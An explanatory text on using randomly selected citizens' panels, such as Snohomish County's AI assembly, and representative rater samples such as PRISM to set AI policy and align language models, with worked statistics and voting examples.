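- a table of every quota group's share of the population, the pool and the panel, with the date on which the organisers set the quotas and any later changes
- the name and version of the selection algorithm, its settings, and each volunteer's chance of selection under a code number
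- for a public lottery, the full list of panels, proof that the organisers published it before the draw, and an explanation of how they generated it
- the features of everyone who declined a seat or dropped out, who replaced them, and the rule for choosing replacements
- the make-up of the group that attended each session and voted, and for a permanent assembly, the combined make-up of all its panels so far

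Some of these records could identify people, because few volunteers share the same age, district, education and opinions. An independent auditor could inspect the full records while the organisers publish only the totals.

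## Convening a randomly selected panel on AI questions

A panel on AI goes through the same stages as one on climate change, but members may know less about the subject at the start, and many experts who could teach them work for companies with a stake in the panel's recommendations. The technology may also have changed by the time the recommendations are ready. Snohomish County, Washington, faced all these difficulties in 2026.

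### Snohomish County

In 2025 the broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS reported that city officials in Washington were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The stories alarmed some councillors in Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 residents. That summer the county council passed a resolution supporting a citizens' assembly on how the county should use AI, and promised to formally receive its recommendations, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The league's Civic Genius programme ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

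The organisers mailed 15,000 letters, or 375 for each of the 40 seats, using addresses from the voter file and tax records. They also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. The extra letters probably widened the pool, though nobody could calculate a person's chance of getting one.

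A tool called Panel then drew 40 volunteers. Barrett and Greene describe the group as a cross-section of the county by age, gender, race and ethnicity, and place of residence. That list includes neither education nor opinions about AI, so the draw may not have corrected for too many people volunteering because they felt strongly about AI. Some members clearly had strong feelings. One told reporters she was "very against AI", and another was a software engineer who used it every day. But reporters look for people with strong views, so the interviews are poor evidence about the whole panel.

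New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes 40 residents deliberating over three weekends. According to Barrett and Greene, 32 people came on the first day and 29 helped produce the final recommendations. The assembly lost 11 of its 40 members, or 28 per cent, even though it provided childcare and paid $500 for about 40 hours. If the missing members were disproportionately young or in insecure housing, like the dropouts Assos and colleagues studied, the people who voted in June matched the county less closely than those drawn in the spring.

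Members heard from academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, then studied a list of the AI tools the county already used. Some were surprised that it included licence-plate cameras and software that suggests questions to emergency call handlers. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an obtuse AI operator, and started drafting proposals. On the third weekend, they voted anonymously on their phones, as KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes. A proposal needed 80 per cent support to pass.

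Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed. Members agreed unanimously on only one, which was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. Seven others got over 95 per cent, so at most one of the 29 voters did not support each of them. Members wanted the county to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, to have an employee check any algorithmic result that harms a resident, and to set up an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county staff. Proposals with between 50 and 80 per cent of the vote appear in the report as having "broad support".

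With 29 voters, a proposal needed 24 votes to reach the 80 per cent threshold, so six people could block it. A proposal to stop the county from using AI to replace an entire department or class of jobs got 79 per cent, which was 23 votes, one short, if everyone voted. Had all 40 members stayed, the threshold would have been 32 votes, and a proposal that passed with 24 would have needed eight more from the 11 missing members. Near-unanimous proposals would have been much less likely to fail. Even if the 29 had been a simple random sample, 24 votes in favour would be compatible with support of about 65 to 92 per cent among residents who had attended the same three weekends.

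Members presented their report to the council on 8 July. The council recognised their work (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Jared Mead, a councillor who had backed the assembly, said that the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it simply filed the report away (Sanford 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). There seems to be no news yet of a law based on the report. The council had agreed in advance to respond to the proposals, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. A written answer to each of the 35 proposals would let residents check what became of them.

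### Taiwan and the company forums

Taiwan's government had already held a larger and quicker assembly in 2024, on fraudulent online adverts made with AI. Audrey Tang, the country's first digital minister, says the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people who were "statistically the same as the wider polity". People wary of scams may be less inclined to answer an unexpected text, so the invitation could have skewed the pool on the subject of the assembly.

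Members met online at 44 virtual tables of about ten. An AI system showed transcripts, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet people to speak and cut interruptions short. Each table could put forward only ideas that everyone there could accept. Tang explains that this rule kept the most drastic proposals from advancing.

Requiring everyone at a table to agree is a strict rule. Suppose that 10 per cent of the public would refuse to accept a proposal and that discussion changes nobody's mind. The probability that a table of ten includes no such person is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so about 15 of the 44 tables could agree on the proposal. If 30 per cent would refuse, the probability falls to under 3 per cent, and perhaps one table could agree. To gauge support for an idea, organisers should therefore count the tables that reached it independently, provided that every table considered it.

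The main international exercises have been deliberative polls, a method Fishkin developed. Researchers survey a sample of the public, give participants briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll about AI chatbots that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta. The poll had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab. An even split would give about 386 per country, enough to estimate opinion in each to within about 5 percentage points if the samples were random.

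A later forum covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports 503 participants from the United States and India, and lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. The companies that ask for the public's views in these forums also decide what to do with them, and unlike Snohomish County's councillors, they don't have to face voters.

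### Finding out whether members change their minds

Two Snohomish members told KNKX how their views had shifted. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to see uses for AI in services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, the software engineer, started to think more about social effects and equity. Both moved towards the middle, but they may not be typical. FIDE North America agreed to evaluate the process, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. A survey of all members before and after would be far more informative than interviews.

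Deliberative polls have such surveys built in, but people drop out between them. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national poll that began with a survey of 1,068 people. They were most excited about using AI to find information and least excited about using it for social interaction. Of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups, 271 (48 per cent) completed the survey after the deliberation.

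Dropout on this scale can look like a change of opinion. Suppose that 60 per cent of 570 people start out enthusiastic about AI and that nobody changes their mind. If 55 per cent of the enthusiasts complete the second survey, but only 36 per cent of the others do, enthusiasts will make up about 70 per cent of those who finish. Enthusiasm would then appear to have risen by about 10 points between the two surveys.

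Researchers can avoid this by comparing each person's second answer with the same person's first. A control group, which answers both surveys without deliberating, helps separate the effect of discussion from that of the news. Neither method shows how the people who left would have reacted, and those who find the discussions one-sided may be among the first to leave. Since all 1,068 people in India answered the opening survey, the researchers could at least check whether those who stayed had started with different opinions from those who left, which isn't possible without an opening survey.

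### A global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for using sortition to govern AI worldwide in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a permanent global assembly was being set up, with climate as its first subject.

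In September 2026 Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang gave such an assembly a more specific purpose. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for the most advanced AI models to improve more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that the AI race will continue anyway, because the US and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage.

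They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down is worth 4 to each side if both do it and nothing to a side that does it alone, while racing is worth 3 whatever the other side does. A side that thinks the other will slow down with probability p expects 4p from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if p is above 75 per cent. Anything that raises each side's confidence that the other will slow down can therefore end the race without force.

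Landemore and Tang think that confidence requires verification and a witness whom every side trusts. Outside evaluators can inspect the labs, but if the labs hire them and set the risk thresholds, a rival government has little reason to believe the results. They propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If a government thinks that racing while its rival slows down would bring lasting dominance, worth 5 instead of 3, it does better by racing even when it is certain its rival will slow down. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness won't stop the race. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. For that reply to hold, both governments would have to believe AI is that dangerous.

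A worldwide lottery would give people who have never used a chatbot a chance of being selected. With 1,000 seats, each member would represent about 8 million people. India and China would get more than 170 seats each on average and the United States about 40, while a country the size of Norway would have no seat in about half of all draws. No list of the world's population exists, so the organisers would have to combine national registers, phone numbers and door-to-door visits of uneven quality. They would also need governments to let them recruit freely. A government able to pressure its own citizens on the panel would weaken the independence the proposal relies on.

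### A faster consultation through AI platforms

A global assembly could take years, so Landemore proposed a quicker first step in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026). AI companies would use their chatbots to ask the public what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI. Live online discussions with AI facilitators would then test and revise the draft. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

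The first stage can reach a very large number of people. Landemore cites a billion monthly users for ChatGPT, more than 900 million for Google's Gemini and a billion for Meta AI. Even if nobody used more than one of them, that would be about 2.9 billion people, a little over a third of the world. Everyone else would be left out, including people who avoid AI because they dislike it, and their views on what it should never do would matter a great deal.

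A consultation of AI users would be self-selected twice, because people choose to use the product and then choose whether to answer. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its Claude models in 159 countries in one week. But as with the panel on the new road, a larger sample doesn't correct for who takes part. If half the world wants stricter limits on AI, and people who don't are twice as likely to reply, measured support would be 33 per cent however many people replied. A random sample of 1,000 people would give a figure much closer to the true 50 per cent.

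Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because its contributors might not represent humanity. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. Those corrections took a long time, but an AI constitution might start to shape products within months. Her plan addresses this delay only if the later assemblies take place. Reporting results by region, as she suggests, would keep Western answers from drowning out African and Indian ones, but it would not bring in people who don't use the platforms.

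The models that summarise the answers could add their own bias. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values and tended to flatten moral differences. Using several models to critique the draft would leave a record of what was rejected and why, but a few companies would still control all the models. An inexpensive safeguard would be to put the same questions to a random sample in several countries, with human analysts, and publish both sets of answers.

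### Objections to panels on AI

In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) argues for public deliberation but acknowledges that AI policy is so complicated and changes so quickly that everyday perspectives are hard to capture. Some Snohomish members arrived not knowing what a large language model was. By June, Mead thought they probably knew more about AI than the councillors who would vote on their proposals. The comparison is fair because the legislators who would otherwise consider these questions are rarely engineers.

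Even after three weekends, panel members still have gaps in their knowledge. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others preferred a limit closer to 5. No single limit suits every system. A licence-plate reader that scans 10,000 plates a day and misreads 5 per cent of them makes 500 mistakes a day, any of which might send the police after the wrong driver, whereas the same error rate in a summary of a planning document might only be a nuisance. Members did better when they recommended that the county classify systems by risk and audit the riskier ones more often. This lets experts work out the figures and allows for technology that didn't exist when the panel met.

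The people who brief a panel can steer it even if everything they say is true. In Snohomish, one speaker was a city councillor who also worked for Dell Technologies. Another ran Civic Marketplace, a firm involved in government procurement that also supported the article by Barrett and Greene. The county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members couldn't question the people they were writing rules for. The councillor Nate Nehring said he would have liked staff to take part. Letting staff answer questions in public, without joining the discussions, might have been a better compromise.

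Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a design more exposed to industry influence. A representative council of 100 people would spend three months learning about AI from materials compiled by experts in government and industry. It would then choose three constitutions, or sets of principles for AI models, from a pool drawn partly from the leading labs. Industry would therefore help shape both what members learn and the options they choose from. To reduce this influence, critics and companies could each choose half the witnesses, and members could call others. Organisers could also brief two panels separately and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

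Whoever sets a panel's question has as much influence as its members. Jessica Rhodes, a member of the Snohomish panel, complained that facilitators kept cutting off discussion of data centres and the environment. The organisers replied that they had to keep to what the county controls. She and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. Allowing every panel to add a minority report would settle such disputes more easily.

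Even a well-briefed panel may be powerless. A county can regulate the software it uses but not the company that makes it, and a company that convenes a forum can ignore the result. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly should replace OpenAI's appointed board members or sit alongside them. That would give randomly selected people real control over a leading lab, but it would also create the accountability problems that Landa and Pevnick raise about lawmakers chosen by lot.

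Landemore's global constitution would rely on reputation, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments and companies that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. But the countries best able to withhold chips are among those that most need restraining. For an ordinary advisory panel, a more modest and realistic demand is that the commissioning body promise beforehand to answer every recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects.

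*AI and Democratic Publics* raises a deeper objection, that lasting, organised publics matter more than one-off panels. A trade union or a patients' group can campaign, sue or turn out voters if a council shelves a report, but by then a panel has disbanded. The 29 Snohomish members exchanged phone numbers on the last day, but that alone puts little pressure on a software company.

People choose to join organised groups, so these groups have the self-selection problem that sortition is meant to correct. Panels and organised groups can work together if a panel supplies a considered judgement and existing groups press for action on it. Tang points out that most of humanity would never be invited to join a global panel chosen by lottery, even one with 10,000 members, so people also need places to take part locally. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation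 to feed into international negotiations. Snohomish's proposed oversight board would be a small, lasting institution of this kind, though its independence would depend on who appoints the members.

### Which questions to give a panel

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides the work of governing AI into separate tasks. Xiyue argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values, because this work benefits from slow, careful discussion and doesn't normally require members to diagnose an urgent technical incident. If a model starts leaking medical records, for example, someone has to switch it off before a panel can meet.

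Most questions combine values with facts, so organisers have to separate them. Snohomish's residents could reasonably decide that a person must review any automated decision that harms someone. Testing should determine whether a given system is accurate enough, once the panel has said which mistakes it minds most. Organisers also need to take care with questions in which panel members have a direct stake. County employees and taxpayers would both have had an obvious interest in the proposal on replacing staff.

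The same division of work between panel members and evaluators would apply to a global assembly on the pace of AI. Its members could say how long they would wait for new medicines in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe, and which risks no company should take on everyone else's behalf. They couldn't tell from a weekend's briefing whether a new model posed one of those risks. Evaluators would have to measure that, preferably ones not hired by the labs or by any single government.

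## Collecting preferences for AI training from a representative sample

Few AI developers convene an assembly before training a model. More often, they collect ratings from people who work alone and don't have to agree with one another, then adjust the model towards the answers those people preferred. Raters therefore affect the model more directly than a panel whose report the company can ignore.

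Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how much the choice of raters matters by letting different groups choose one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people at random from a sample matched to the US population. They also drew groups of 100 made up of only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the whole population rated poorly, and all-male groups also chose worse than mixed ones. Compared with mixed groups, all-white groups appeared to choose models that gave the whole population higher average satisfaction but gave people who weren't white lower satisfaction.

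### How far groups differ

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to talk to two unnamed models at once and choose between them. Among the 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that samples matter.

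Ratings of single qualities can differ more sharply. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) covers ratings by 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated answers 44 per cent higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

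On other questions, preferences differ little between groups. *HumT DumT* (2025) found no significant difference by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models in how much PRISM's raters liked human-sounding answers. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found no significant evidence that location, language or experience affected people's overall preference for answers edited to reduce harm, although speakers of South Asian languages chose those answers less often than native English speakers did.

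### Disagreement within groups

Matching the ages of raters to those of the population can correct an estimate of public preferences, but it doesn't reduce disagreement among the public. Suppose that half of a population is under 45, and that 70 per cent of younger people but only 40 per cent of older people prefer a chatty answer to a plain one. Overall, 55 per cent prefer the chatty answer. If four-fifths of the raters are young, its measured support rises to 64 per cent, and a quota on age would bring it back to 55. But 45 per cent of the public would still prefer the plain answer, including 30 per cent of younger people.

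Even a 30-point gap between the age groups accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance, a standard measure of how much individuals differ. The total variance is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475, of which the gap contributes 0.15², or 0.0225.

Group differences also explain a small share of the variation in real ratings. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight datasets in which people judged whether text or images were harmful. On average, demographics explained about 5 per cent of the estimated variation in raters' general strictness. Cultural zone, a grouping of countries by shared values, also explained about 5 per cent when tested separately.

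Even a small share of the variance can matter a great deal for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that if developers ignored culture, they would mark roughly 10 per cent of items as safe when people from some cultural background consider them unsafe. Recruiting raters from more countries would help find those items, but it would not reveal what any one rater thinks. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns against inferring individual judgments from group averages.

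Individual tastes vary widely on Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active users. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04 using one standard method and 0.43 using another, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Rankings built from one person's votes are noisy, so the lower figure probably exaggerates the disagreement.

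In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) reduced this problem by estimating users' tastes jointly from about 115,000 Arena votes. They simulated a system that picks the best of ten models' answers. Using only the prompt, the system beat the best single model in 54 per cent of predicted choices. Using the user's tastes as well raised that to 65 per cent. However, Arena's users are anonymous, so some of these tastes may vary with age or nationality.

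### The main collections

Several projects have tried to gather preferences from a broader public than the usual rating workforce.

| Project | People | Recruited through | Matched to the population on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Prolific | Age, gender and ethnicity, in the UK and US samples only |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | PureSpectrum | Age, gender, income and geography |
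| Community Alignment, survey | 15,000 | YouGov | Age, gender, education and region, plus race in the US |
| Community Alignment, raters | 3,603 | A data-labelling platform | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 |
| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | About 1,000 | Not named | No matching reported |

PRISM links each person's ratings to a detailed profile. Its participants were born in 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, often on topics such as abortion or religion. The models' rankings depended on who took part. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. No model was the favourite of a majority. The best one available to Americans had a 45 per cent chance of being someone's first choice when shown with three others. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the full sample leans towards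 white, Western and educated people, and that everyone in it speaks English.

Collective Constitutional AI asked people for principles instead of ratings. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had 1,002 American adults use Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, offensive or unclear, which left 275. They then gave each statement a score:

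score = share of opinion group A that agrees × share of opinion group B that agrees

The software had found these two groups by looking for people who voted alike. Multiplying the shares favours statements that both groups accept. A statement with 86 per cent support in each group scores 0.74, while one with 100 per cent in one group and 72 per cent in the other scores 0.72. The cut-off was about 0.723, so only the first would have passed, although both have the same average support. The researchers merged the successful statements into a constitution of 75 clauses and trained a model on it.

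They also trained an otherwise identical model on the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models. The two models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. It was also more willing to directly answer questions such as whether the moon landing was faked. However, its answers to political survey questions resembled Americans' answers slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's emphasis on impartiality led the model to decline such questions more often. The experiment cannot show whether using a representative sample made the difference, because the researchers did not train a model on an unrepresentative group's principles.

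For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in samples that closely matched the national populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular advice. Their choices varied widely in every country, but the answers that 21 language models gave in English covered only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. The researchers then hired 3,603 other people to make the 233,319 comparisons in the Community Alignment training dataset, so the survey's close match to the five populations doesn't extend to the dataset's raters.

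OpenAI has used public input to revise its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive prompts. They agreed about 80 per cent of the time with an AI model that ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

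*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a January 2026 follow-up, turned the same participants' reasons into written criteria for 986 prompts. It used these criteria to score new answers and tested the scores against the preferences of 982 people, some of whom had taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, which they matched for about 75 per cent of pairs.

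### Opt-in samples and random invitation

None of these projects appears to have invited people at random from its target population. Prolific and PureSpectrum supply people who have signed up for paid studies, and YouGov normally draws on members of its own panel. A company running such an opt-in online panel offers a survey to members with the required characteristics until it has filled every quota. The final sample can match the census exactly on age, gender and region even though nobody outside the panel could have taken part.

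As with trust in government in the earlier example, quotas can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded. If half of a population uses chatbots every week, and these users are four times as likely as others to join an online panel, whatever their age or gender, they will make up 80 per cent of the panel and of any quota sample drawn from it. The gap matters if people who use chatbots less often want different things from chatbots than weekly users do.

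Some projects narrowed their samples further. Huang and colleagues screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They cite a survey from March 2023 in which 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter could have excluded a large part of the public. OpenAI required participants to read English.

With random invitation, organisers would know whom they had invited, could send reminders and extra letters, and could give everyone on their list some chance of taking part. People would still self-select, as the assemblies' low response rates show. Random invitation would also cost more than using an online panel, which can supply raters without any letters. At an acceptance rate of 3 per cent, recruiting 1,000 raters would take about 33,000 invitations. Recruitment on this scale is possible, as Taiwan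 showed by texting 200,000 random phone numbers.

### The cost of weighting

Developers can weight an unbalanced sample of raters afterwards, as pollsters do, but this makes the results less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

In the earlier example, 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates volunteered from a population divided equally between the two. Suppose all 400 become raters, with a weight of 1/15 for each graduate and 1/5 for each non-graduate. The weights add up to 40, and their squares add up to 5⅓. The effective sample size is 1,600 ÷ 5⅓, or 300, so the 400 raters give an estimate only as precise as 300 equally weighted raters would. For a question that divides people evenly, the standard error rises from 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points.

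Weighting still wastes less data than discarding ratings to balance the sample. A developer who kept 100 people from each group would have only 200 people's ratings. But if each rating is expensive, it may be better to choose a balanced panel before collecting any, as in the lottery-based training experiments described in the next section.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size sharply when a group is scarce. With 380 graduates and 20 non-graduates, each non-graduate would need 19 times a graduate's weight, and the effective sample size would fall to 76. One careless non-graduate could distort the results as much as 19 careless graduates. The formula measures only random error. If the 20 non-graduates who signed up like chatbots far more than other non-graduates do, weighting will give their unrepresentative views more influence.

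### Choices that a sample leaves open

Even with a perfectly representative sample, a developer would still have to decide what people rate, how long they have to think about it and what to do when they disagree.

The choice of prompts can change which model people prefer. In PRISM, a small open model called Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects and badly when people could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The answers on offer also limit which preferences people can express. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for comfort after a loss. If both answers are secular, a religious rater can't show that they would prefer a religious one. When they sampled four answers independently from a model in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the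 model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent.

They then used PRISM's prompts to train models towards particular values, with an AI judge choosing the preferred answers. Training on the usual answers barely worked, but with the more varied answers, the trained models beat the originals in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The judge's preferences were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the more varied answers, and more representative raters could not have produced it.

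Quick comparisons also hide people's reasons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Nearly half (49 per cent) mentioned truthfulness, and no other value was mentioned by more than a quarter. Among those who mentioned truthfulness, some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Other participants distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if asked, which a choice between two answers can't record.

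People may express different preferences after more reflection. OpenAI notes that its participants judged answers in isolation, so someone could approve of erotica without considering how to protect children. *What are human values* (2024) tested a slower method, in which 500 Americans explained the values behind their advice on three divisive questions and judged which values were wiser. Afterwards, 89 per cent felt well represented by the process, though this does not show that a model trained on these values would satisfy the public. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest.

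Finally, a developer has to combine conflicting preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three answers.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three reasonable voting rules pick three different winners:

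- The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares two answers at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Since these results form a circle, the rule ignores the narrowest one, and B wins.

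According to Conitzer and colleagues, some standard forms of preference-based training implicitly use the Borda count, a voting method in which near-copies of an answer can distort the result. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. A developer then adds a slightly worse copy of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. With two points for each first place and one for each second, B gets 140 points and A gets 120, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind. Language models often produce several similar answers, so this could easily happen in practice.

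A maximal lottery can also settle the matter. It picks an answer at random, with the odds set so that no alternative would beat its pick on average, counting margins of victory. For the 23 people above, it would choose B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies this approach to the votes that Petrova and colleagues collected. A lottery avoids always favoring the same people, but users might reasonably object if a model's policy on a serious question depended on chance.

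Researchers also choose whether to remove conflicts from the data. The full version of CoVal keeps criteria that contradict one another. For example, for a prompt about the economics of polygyny in Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary and others wanted Islamic context. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects participants' dominant views.

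Some disagreements don't need a collective answer, because a model can treat different users differently. When Fradkin and colleagues told a model about a user's tastes, their simulation predicted that the user would prefer the resulting answer to the model's usual one 68 per cent of the time. Tailoring answers in this way works for length or tone, where the user is the main person affected. It doesn't settle whether a model should help someone write thousands of targeted political messages, because the recipients also have a stake.

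## Training a model on the preferences of a panel drawn by lottery

When a single model has to serve everyone, its developer must decide how much each rater's preferences count. In February 2026, Sana and colleagues proposed deciding this the way a citizens' assembly chooses its members, with quotas and a lottery. They treated 1,394 PRISM raters as a pool of volunteers, set quotas on seven features to match the adult population of the United States, and used Leximin to find a lottery over panels of 145 raters.

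The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains a model only on its members' comparisons. The Soft Panel method keeps every rater's comparisons but weights each rater by their probability of selection, so someone with a 20 per cent chance of being selected counts twice as much as someone with a 10 per cent chance.

### The two objectives

Both methods use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate scoring model. Training tries to minimise a quantity called the loss. For one comparison,

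loss = −ln σ(β × (r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the answer the rater preferred, and r₂ is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and the constant β, set to 0.1, controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Before training, r₁ and r₂ are both zero, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer.

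Let Lᵢ be the average loss over all of rater i's comparisons. Averaging within each person first means that someone who made 80 comparisons has no more influence than someone who made 20. If the panel has k members and rater i has selection probability πᵢ, the two objectives are:

Hard Panel = (sum of Lᵢ over the panel's members) ÷ k

Soft Panel = (sum of πᵢLᵢ over all raters) ÷ (sum of πᵢ over all raters)

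The Soft Panel objective is the average of the Hard Panel objective over the panels the lottery could draw. Rater i adds Lᵢ/k to the Hard Panel objective when on the panel and nothing otherwise, so rater i's average contribution is πᵢLᵢ/k. The average objective is therefore the sum of πᵢLᵢ over all raters, divided by k. Since every panel has k members, the selection probabilities add up to k, so this average equals the Soft Panel objective.

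We can check this with the seven-person pool from earlier. For a panel of two, leximin gave Dan and Eli a 3/8 chance each and everyone else 1/4. Suppose a model's loss is 1 for Dan and for Eli, and 0 for the others. The Hard Panel objective is 1/2 when the panel includes one of them, which happens three-quarters of the time, and 0 when the panel is Fay and Gus, so its average is 3/8. The Soft Panel objective is (3/8 + 3/8) ÷ 2, which is also 3/8.

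This equality holds for a given model at a given point in training. Each training step depends on the steps before it, so Soft Panel training doesn't necessarily produce the average of the models that different panels would have produced. The equality was also only approximate in the experiment, because Sana and colleagues divided by the total weight in each small batch of comparisons instead of the total for the whole dataset.

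### The experiment

Sana and colleagues trained base versions of Meta's Llama models, not yet trained to hold a conversation, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Besides using the two panel methods, they trained models on the preferences of all PRISM raters and on the part of PRISM that its creators had matched to the US population.

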